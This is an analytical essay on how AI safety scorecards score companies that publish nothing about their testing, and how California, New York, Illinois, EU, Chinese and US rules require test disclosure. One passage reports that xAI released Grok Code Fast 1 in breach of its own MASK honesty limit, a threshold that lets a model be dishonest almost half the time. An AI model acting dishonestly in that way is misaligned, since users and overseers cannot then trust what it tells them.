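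Readers could easily miss this change. *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, an undated beSpacific post, quotes SaferAI as saying, "We rate frontier AI companies' risk management practices." That description fits the first edition better and may date from it. Semafor's headline also referred to "practices", although the article explained that SaferAI had reviewed frameworks. Even the current scoring scale mixes practices with frameworks. A framework earns 75% on a criterion if, among other things, "implementation appears thorough", which the raters can't judge from a document about future plans.

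### Companies without a framework

The table covers the 12 companies that kept their Seoul summit promise to publish a framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, six others made the same promise but had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (listed by FLI as Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. SaferAI names all eight in a footnote and gives them no score.

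By SaferAI's own definition, a company with no framework would score 0%, since it has mentioned none of the 65 subjects in one. Leaving out companies with no framework is understandable in a study of what frameworks contain, but it affects the median. Adding the six companies that broke their promise, at 0% each, would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%, and adding Alibaba and DeepSeek as well would lower it to 10.5%.

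Leaving Mistral out also makes Cohere, at 8%, look like the worst company, even though Mistral has promised less. A developer with a weak framework can avoid last place by not publishing it. FLI, by contrast, gave Mistral an F for the same gap.

### Should silence lower a company's score?

Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may be too low for a company that manages risk well but publishes little about it, and too high for one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They cite the release of Grok 4 without a model card as an example of a broken promise, although xAI's framework was still a draft at the time.

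SaferAI defends giving low marks when a company publishes nothing about a practice by saying that it chose practices companies ought to document publicly. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but SaferAI considers that exposure part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

This is convincing when the value of a practice depends on other people knowing about it. For example, one criterion covers whether a company will stop developing or deploying a model if it can't make its safeguards strong enough. Outsiders can't hold a company to an intention they have never heard of, so Cohere's 0% on this criterion is fair even if its executives privately intend to stop.

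The defence is weaker when a criterion concerns what a company has. One criterion is whether the company "has a committee advising management on decisions involving risk". An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils, but the current version mentions only an "appropriate governance function" and similar bodies. SaferAI gave the company 10%, while noting in the same entry that it has "a large number of councils that advise management". That score is wrong as an answer to whether Google DeepMind has such a committee, though it is reasonable to mark the framework down for not naming the councils, since the names would help outsiders find out who had approved a release.

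Missing evidence about security is harder to judge, because a detailed description could help a thief. xAI wrote that its security could stop a motivated attacker without government backing from stealing critical information about its models, but SaferAI gave it 0% for defining its security measures because it did not describe them. Amazon described its measures in detail and received 90%, which supports SaferAI's view that companies can publish this information safely. But Amazon sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to advertise its security that xAI may lack.

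Legal liability makes missing commitments harder to interpret. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that kept all its safety practices but deleted the specific promises from its framework would reduce its legal risk, but its SaferAI score would fall. Whatever the reason, some frameworks have become vaguer. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats and to let outsiders test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it had dropped the commitment to outside testing. SaferAI lowered the company's scores. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the company weakened its practices or only changed the wording. Still, a deleted promise is more informative than one the company never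 made, because someone at the company decided to remove it.

SaferAI's ratings also don't account for broken promises. xAI received 50% on the criterion about stopping, tied with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for the highest score. The raters reasoned that xAI's limits for releasing a model could count as a policy of holding back deployment. xAI broke one of those limits, the MASK honesty rule, when it released Grok Code Fast 1, but the score doesn't reflect this because the raters assume companies will keep their promises. They also check only whether a framework contains a process or limit, not whether it is good, so xAI got credit for a limit that allows a model to be dishonest almost half the time.

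According to the paper, outsiders can't distinguish good private practice from broken promises without independent auditing. This is too pessimistic about broken promises. Outsiders caught xAI breaking a promise because the promise contained a number and xAI published the result. The claim is more accurate for good work that a company keeps private, because outsiders have no published result to compare with the promise.

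SaferAI gives companies one way to keep details private. For security measures and safeguards against misuse, it scores a framework on either its detailed public description or strong outside verification, whichever gives the higher score. This is a sensible way to treat undisclosed details, but it has made no difference so far because no company scored higher for outside verification than for its own description. Most scored 0% for verification. A company would also have to describe the verification in its framework, so a confidential audit not mentioned there would earn nothing.

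### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference to SaferAI scoring only explicit promises, while other scorecards also count safety research and model cards.

Meta did especially well on risk modelling, or working out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. In one of its published scenarios, an AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling and Google DeepMind scored 13%, which gave Meta a 2.8-point advantage in the overall rating. Google DeepMind made up 2.5 of those points by covering more kinds of risk, including manipulation and loss of control, but it lost points elsewhere for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

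One different score could reverse the order of the two companies, which are only about three quarters of a point apart before rounding. Google DeepMind scored 10% on promising to stop when safeguards fall short. If it had matched Meta's 50%, it would have gained 1.3 points and finished ahead. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), using SaferAI's own indicators, gave Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework and Meta a C-. FLI's reviewers graded later and may have seen revised documents, but their grades suggest that judging companies on their frameworks doesn't automatically put Meta first.

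The gap between Meta and Google DeepMind differs in size between the two scorecards, which is better evidence that the two kinds of rating can disagree. The companies are almost level on promises, but Google DeepMind is far ahead once research and model cards count. Someone who relied on SaferAI alone would miss most of that lead, and someone who relied on AI Lab Watch might not realise that Meta had made some of the more specific promises in the industry. Neither scorecard can give credit for tests that a company has neither promised nor published. If Meta had run excellent biology tests but kept the plan and results private, its scores would still be 21% and 5%.

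## How else could a rating treat silence?

FLI's reviewers can fail a company on testing when they find no information about its tests, and SaferAI's raters give 0% when a framework doesn't mention a subject. Raters could instead score only what companies disclose, or record missing information separately from failure. They could also check whether companies kept their promises, rely on a specialist's judgement, or publish the best and worst scores that fit the evidence.

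### Scoring disclosure alone

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. A company earned a point for each of 100 yes/no indicators on which it disclosed enough, and no point where it was silent. Scoring silence this way is accurate in an index that is meant to measure only transparency.

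The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers also made the indicators stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

A high score is weak evidence of safety testing, because only five of the 100 indicators concern a model's risks. Many of the others cover training data, computing power and how people use the model. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and OpenAI scored 35. Yet OpenAI earned the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results at release, and Writer did not. The only other companies to earn it were AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM.

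Even in this index, one indicator can mix up testing and disclosure. A company gets no point for risk evaluation if it ran no tests, kept the results private, or published them late. Google, which published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release, didn't score on this indicator.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the index. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. When companies responded to their draft scores, the scores rose by nearly 10 points on average. The researchers also contacted ten more companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not score them.

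A company's score also depends on which subjects the rating covers. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models vote on whether public documents covered each subject in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. Safety evaluations and critical risks made up 45% of the score, and xAI got about 80%. Part of the gap between this score and the 14 from Wan's team probably reflects newer documents, since Wan's team judged Grok 3 and Mamirov's team reviewed Grok 4.1. But xAI's cards are mostly about safety tests, so a score that emphasises those tests will favour the company.

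### Giving missing information its own label

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 45 entries for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in all. The researchers wrote "None found" if they found no public information, "None" if they had confirmed that something was absent, and "Not applicable" if the question didn't apply to the agent. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

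The researchers found no information for 227 entries. A February 2026 press release from the University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave an earlier count of 198. Gaps were much more common in the safety entries, where 135 of 240 were empty. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

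These figures partly reflect a decision to ignore documents about the underlying model, so an agent built on a thoroughly tested model can still have empty safety entries. Staufer defends the decision by arguing that an agent's tools, memory and planning affect its safety, and that tests of the model alone may miss those effects.

The labels are clearly better than a zero, but summaries sometimes drop them. Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. The project's website, the AI Agent Index, shortens this to "23/30 have no third-party testing", which treats missing information as missing tests. In its press release, the University of Cambridge accuses developers of "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which assumes that such evidence exists.

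The index also gives no overall score, so anyone who wants to rank the labs has to calculate their own and may well count every "None found" as a zero.

### Scoring promises kept

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point if the researchers found public evidence from the company itself that it had done what it promised. Otherwise it got zero, whether the evidence was weak or missing. They did not count leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

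OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, got the point for red-teaming that covered every risk named in the commitments.

The researchers defend their rule as fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The rule does treat companies evenly, but the score doesn't measure promises kept, because a company could keep a promise without publishing any proof.

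The study's scores can also be too high. Its highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and similar ways of identifying AI-made images and audio. Half of the companies got full marks because they made no models that generate images or audio. It would have been better to mark those companies "not applicable".

### Relying on a specialist

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch largely alone and can consider almost any evidence about a company. For example, Stein-Perlman noticed that xAI had removed the name of an outside tester from the Grok 4 card, a change that a rater with a fixed checklist might easily have missed.

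The scores are harder to interpret because a reader can't tell from a 0% alone whether Stein-Perlman knew that a company had done nothing or just didn't know of anything it had done. In the version of Stein-Perlman (2025) online in July 2025, OpenAI scored 32% for sharing information about risks and 0% for planning for dangerous capabilities. Half of the 14 scores in those two categories were 0%. Visitors to the site can open each score for more detail.

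In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted not feeling "great about the numbers" but argued that they were much better than nothing. One commenter called them guesswork and asked what a score of 37% would mean.

A specialist may also know things that are hard to score. In the discussion of an earlier version, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader suggested that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but couldn't find objective criteria based on public information that would show it. Including the impression might have made the score more accurate, but readers couldn't have checked it.

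Specialists can also read too much into silence, as Stein-Perlman probably did in inferring that xAI had not tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

### Publishing a range

A rating could score each company twice, counting every unknown practice as absent the first time and as present the second. If a company is known to have k of n practices and another u are unknown, its score lies between k/n and (k + u)/n.

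For example, in the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found evidence of outside testing for three of 30 agents and no information for 23. If none of the remaining four had any, the number of agents with outside testing was between 3 and 26, or 10% to 87%. That range is a much more honest summary than "23/30 have no third-party testing", but it's much less useful to someone choosing an agent.

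A range can be so wide that it tells readers almost nothing about a single company. The index had information on Manus, which makes an AI agent, in only one of its eight safety entries. That entry must be the incident record, because the researchers list Manus among the agents with reported security incidents or concerns. The other seven entries, which include guardrails and safety evaluations, are blank, so Manus could have anything from none of these to all of them.

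A range can't rank two companies whose ranges overlap, and journalists may report only the end that makes the better headline. But it shows how much of a low score comes from missing information.

### A secretive lab under each method

Suppose a lab called Larch is rated on ten equally important testing practices, all of which it has promised to follow. It follows eight, including thorough biology and cyber tests, but has no outside testing and runs no uplift trials. It publishes nothing.

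The table shows Larch's results if it stays silent, if it admits only the two gaps, and if it publishes everything. The disclosure score gives a point for any clear answer, including "no". For each practice Larch hasn't disclosed, the specialist thinks there is a 40% chance that Larch has it.

| Method | Larch publishes nothing | Larch admits only the two gaps | Larch publishes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
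| Disclosure alone | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Separate label | 10 "None found" | 2 "None", 8 "None found" | 8 present, 2 "None" |
| Promises kept | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Specialist's estimate | 4 of 10 | 3.2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Range | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 | 8 |

A second silent lab with none of the ten practices would get the same result as Larch under four of the methods, because a scoring rule can't recover undisclosed facts. The specialist could tell the two labs apart, but only with information from another source, such as former employees.

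The methods differ more in the incentives they create. Publishing everything raises Larch's result under every method except the range, which narrows to 8. If Larch admits just the two gaps, only its disclosure score improves. The top of the range falls, and so does the specialist's estimate, unless the admission makes the specialist trust Larch more. The specialist would need to raise the chance for each of the other eight practices from 40% to 50% to bring the estimate back to 4.

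A disclosure score would give the second lab 10 out of 10 if it published an honest "no" for all ten practices, without having run a single test. Wan and colleagues avoid this for risk evaluations by requiring labs to both run the test and report it.

### Should silence count as failure?

A lab that has tested its model may still have reasons not to publish the results. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation takes dedicated staff and can reveal valuable details about how a company trains its models. One company told Wan's team that it was too busy to prepare a report. If publishing existing results were easy, a silent lab would probably have nothing to publish, and marking it down would rarely be unfair.

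Those burdens come mostly from producing a long report. A lab could use a single page to list its tests, when it ran them, who ran them and what it concluded. Even a page could cause legal trouble if the results were bad, and Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits is one reason companies publish less about risks than about abilities. But that fear is a reason to suspect bad results rather than excuse the silence. Because a page takes little work, refusing to publish even that is much stronger grounds for suspicion than publishing a page but no full system card.

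Supporters of a strict rule also argue that the developer should bear the burden of proof because it created the risk and holds the records, while outsiders have neither the model's internal files nor the right to demand them. In an AI Lab Watch post on commitments, Stein-Perlman argued that a lab that takes a good action should generally announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate it. This seems right, especially for companies that made public promises.

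A burden of proof settles what people should do when evidence is missing, but it doesn't supply the evidence. A hospital can reasonably refuse to buy a model whose maker won't show its test results, without concluding that the maker ran no tests. A rating meant to support this decision can use the label "not demonstrated". "Did not test" is a factual claim that a burden of proof can't establish.

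The third argument is that if a rating ignores missing information or assumes the best, labs with poor practices will have an incentive to hide them, much as companies with bad news do in Dye's model of disclosure. The transparency index shows the problem on a small scale. Microsoft declined to take part and got no score, which a company would usually prefer to a very low score. xAI also submitted nothing, but it got 14 because the researchers considered it too important to leave out.

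A separate label need not be lenient. A rating can show "no evidence found" in red at the top of a company's entry, and customers can treat it as a reason not to buy. It is also unclear how well low scores get companies to disclose more. The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because companies disclosed new information to the researchers. It then fell to 41, and the number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 to 7. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top. If so, penalties may lead a silent lab to publish a short document but not a good system card.

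The main objection to counting silence as failure is that it misstates what people know. Defenders can reply that raters explain their rules, as Wang and colleagues do very clearly, but few readers look up what a zero means. Even a project with careful labels can lose the distinction between silence and failure on its own website, as the AI Agent Index did.

A strict rule also favours labs that write well. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all had a model card, and three quarters of the models had safety-specific fields. How often a card used safety terms depended mainly on which company had written it. Many safety sections contained only broad warnings, such as "may generate harmful content",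 and didn't describe any test. A rater who only checked whether a card mentioned safety would give credit for these warnings and none to Larch.

Raters can reduce this problem by asking for specifics. Wan and colleagues, for instance, stopped giving a point for descriptions as vague as "text generation". But a stricter standard for documents doesn't help a lab that tests its models well but writes nothing, and it may widen the gap in ratings between that lab and a competitor with a large communications team.

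Another problem with a zero is that readers can't tell from it what to ask for. Outsiders should ask Larch for the results of eight practices and ask it to start the other two, but a score of 0 out of 10 suggests that it should start all ten. Something like this may have happened with the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies 0% in this area, and the average was 17%. (Their results section puts the average at 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored 0% and none of the other five scored above 66.7%.) In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, partly because the index had led some of them to publish more. The two studies covered different companies and used different standards, and some companies may have improved their security in the meantime. Still, it appears that some of the companies with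 zeros should have been asked what security they already had, rather than asked to add more.

Finally, a strict rule gives a lab no reason to admit a gap. Z.ai admitted one to FLI and got the same F as silent companies. A rating could fix this with a separate credit for candour. Wan and colleagues already do something similar: a company that lacks a piece of information can get the point by saying so and naming the company it depends on for the answer. The credit should be small, because a lab shouldn't be able to earn a good safety rating by admitting that it did nothing.

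On balance, the arguments for strictness justify penalizing a lab for failing to publish, but the arguments against it are reasons not to present that penalty as a finding about tests. A rating can do both by scoring disclosure separately and marking undisclosed tests as unknown. Larch would then get a very bad disclosure score and an unknown testing score, which accurately describes what outsiders know.

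### When a lab has good reason to withhold results

Some details are dangerous to publish, as the White House and Seoul commitments recognised. A full account of a biology test might show an attacker which steps a model can help with and how to ask. Disclosure scores can penalise a lab for withholding such details. Wan and colleagues give a point for publishing the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat a company's risk evaluations. Only IBM published them. A responsible lab might decide to lose that point by withholding the code and prompts for a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons.

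A lab can usually report a test result without revealing dangerous details, as Anthropic did with its DNA design test for Mythos 5.1. The score gives outsiders some idea of the danger, and an attacker would learn very little from it.

Security is a similar case. Wan and colleagues accept that complete openness about how a company protects its model weights could make them easier to steal. But they found that at least one company met each of their three security indicators, not necessarily the same company each time, so the others could probably publish more without much risk. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for silence on other subjects, yet both disclosed enough about theft prevention to earn the point for it.

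A lab may lack the authority to publish findings it has shared with a government or another company. Wan and colleagues generally give the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract. That is a good model for other ratings, because the company has to explain its silence to get the point.

Protecting commercial secrets is a weaker excuse for silence. It can justify withholding training methods, but a lab can report that its model failed a cyber test without revealing how it built the model. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity is weaker still, since staying silent for that reason protects the company at the expense of people who might be harmed.

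None of these reasons normally requires a lab to hide that it ran a test, when it did so, or whether the result led to extra safeguards. A lab with a dangerous biology result could publish those facts, explain why it was withholding the rest, and name the government institute that had seen the details. Raters could then mark the test as reported and its quality as unknown.

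## Who must be shown the test results by law?

Some governments can now make a company publish, while a scorecard can only lower its grade for publishing nothing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues noted that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. Since then New York has finalised its law and Illinois has passed one.

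Under such a law, how strongly a lab's silence suggests that it did not test depends on who must receive the results. In the earlier invented example, 80% of labs test their models, and 95% of those that don't test publish nothing. If the law requires publication and only 5% of the labs that tested disobey, the chance that a silent lab tested falls from 80% to about 17%. If the law requires labs to send results only to a regulator, perhaps 90% of the labs that tested will publish nothing, and the chance falls only to 79%. A law requiring publication also makes the missing report a possible offence, whether or not the lab ran the tests.

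| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who sees the test results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The public, in summary, by the day of release | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The public, in summary | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The public, in summary, and an outside auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
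| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public, in summary | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | The Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SpaceXAI is well above that threshold because its parent company's revenue counts toward the total.

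A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card containing all this is enough. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

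SB 53 doesn't require developers to run any specific test. A developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and must then follow that description. The duty to test therefore comes mostly from the company's own promises. If a company promises in its framework to run a virology test on every frontier model, it breaks the law by skipping one. If it promises only "appropriate evaluations", the Attorney General would find a violation much harder to prove. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as a deliberate bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get some power to check it.

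When the report is due depends on the definition of "deploy". A company deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, so a limited release to selected customers counts, but lending the model to an outside group mainly for evaluation does not. Forkast's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5* reports that users of the coding tool Cursor got Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, a day before what it calls the public launch. If the law covers Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI owed its report on 8 July.

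SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive's public assurance that a model was tested is therefore somewhat more credible in California than it was when Grok 4 came out in 2025.

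SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used only internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so the lack of a public report on an unreleased model doesn't show whether the company has assessed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal use a company must disclose. They recommend publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

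The bill was stricter before it was amended. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that lawmakers also dropped a requirement for outside audits.

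### How a company can avoid reporting in California

A frontier developer below the $500 million threshold must still publish a transparency report, but the report only has to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to mention safety tests. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing faces no fine under the law.

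The computing threshold leaves out other companies. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and used 37 billion parameters to process each one. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. DeepSeek's later models may be bigger, but a lab can clearly build a widely used model that the law doesn't cover. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, could produce more such models.

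OpenAI declined to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Under SB 53, a developer can't decide that for itself, because the definition depends on the computing power used for the original training run and any later training. But companies often keep these figures secret, so outsiders may not know whether a model is covered or whether a missing report is a breach. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify them.

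Developers partly decide what counts as a new model. The law requires a report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and the company's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. A company could train a model for another four months, release it under nearly the same name, and conclude that it owes no new report. The Attorney General could challenge an absurd definition but might not succeed against one that is only lenient.

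Companies may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a good rule because readers can tell a result the company is withholding from a test it never mentions, and the full version is kept as evidence for a later investigation. Its weakness is that a company decides for itself, at least at first, what is a trade secret.

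SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If such a contract required the developer to keep a test secret, the developer might not have to summarise the test, and the public might never learn that the contract existed.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought the law into line with California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the law has two tiers and places the heaviest duties on large developers, which must publish and follow a framework. Developers will also have to file disclosures with the state and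 report safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law most in who will administer it. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office could in principle settle questions that California leaves to companies, such as how much detail a summary needs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The act does not apply until January 2027, so a company that released a model in 2026 without a report did not violate it.

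Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which also requires public transparency reports for new frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the reports cover much the same information as California's, including the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Summaries about internal use go to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

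The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its substantive duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The most important of these is a yearly audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer, a company must pay an independent third party to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

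Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state. The other American duties mostly produce documents that companies write about themselves, whereas an auditor who finds a promised biology test in the framework can ask for the test records. The audit will be less useful if the framework promised no test. The public will see only the summary, and the audit will come too late for users deciding on launch day whether to trust a model.

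### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires tests as well as reports. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

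The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing is the simplest way to show compliance. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each systemic-risk model and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report first. The full report covers the risk assessment, the evaluations and the safeguards. It must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and evaluate other models, a provision that Charnock and colleagues quote.

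The public may see much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercial secrets. A company could therefore meet all its European duties without publishing a system card.

This affects two companies with failing grades. Mistral signed the Code in 2025. If its Large 3 model counts as a systemic-risk model, Mistral should have sent the AI Office a report on its tests, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no public mention of any dangerous capability test. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which requires model reports. If Grok 4.5 was on sale in Europe on launch day, the AI Office may already have had a report while the public had nothing. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show compliance another way.

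The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. On paper, then, a company has far more reason to fear the penalty for not sending the Commission a confidential report than the penalty for not publishing a report California requires.

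### China

China began requiring companies to satisfy a regulator before launch earlier than the United States or Europe did. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to that public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers the main chatbots.

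GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out what the assessment should check in the training data, the model's answers and the provider's safety measures. The standard is formally only recommended, but companies use it to prepare their filings. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, violations of individuals' rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

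The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document called TC260-003. It required a provider to compile at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks, test its model on at least 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it was not supposed to answer. It could refuse no more than 5% of a third set, made up of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so a model that refused everything would fail.

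These tests measure what a finished service will say, and some are stricter than what many Western companies report about refusals. But they don't measure what the model could do with its refusals removed. A chatbot could refuse every question about pathogens, pass the Chinese assessment easily, and still be able to help someone make a weapon once a user had removed its safeguards. This gap is especially serious for Chinese labs because many of them release their models' weights.

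FLI found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks. It judged that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership, and urged all three to go beyond "passive deference to regulation". A Chinese lab may therefore have tested content safety thoroughly for the Cyberspace Administration, published none of the results, and never tested for dangerous capabilities. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the filing. A chatbot's listing is good evidence that somebody ran content tests, which a blank scorecard entry would not show, but it is almost no evidence about biological or cyberattack risks.

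Chinese experts have begun to recommend more testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-hosted World Internet Conference, advises developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. The document doesn't represent those companies' positions and isn't binding, but it makes it harder for them to dismiss such tests as a foreign concern. Its survey of 24 countries, based on public information, found most of them weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions.

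### Early access for the US government

No U.S. federal law requires a safety report, but the government has had early access to some models since the summer of 2026. An executive order that June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. Within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export controls, citing national security. FLI notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the result was in practice a licensing system. A company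 that has seen a competitor's product pulled from the market has a strong reason to offer access, even if the order calls doing so voluntary.

The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't establish which tests officials run during the access period, what result would hold up a release, or how much a company has to hand over. Government access makes it more likely that somebody has tested a leading American model, but it adds nothing to what users can read. It could even leave them with less, if a company cites national security to justify redacting its California report.

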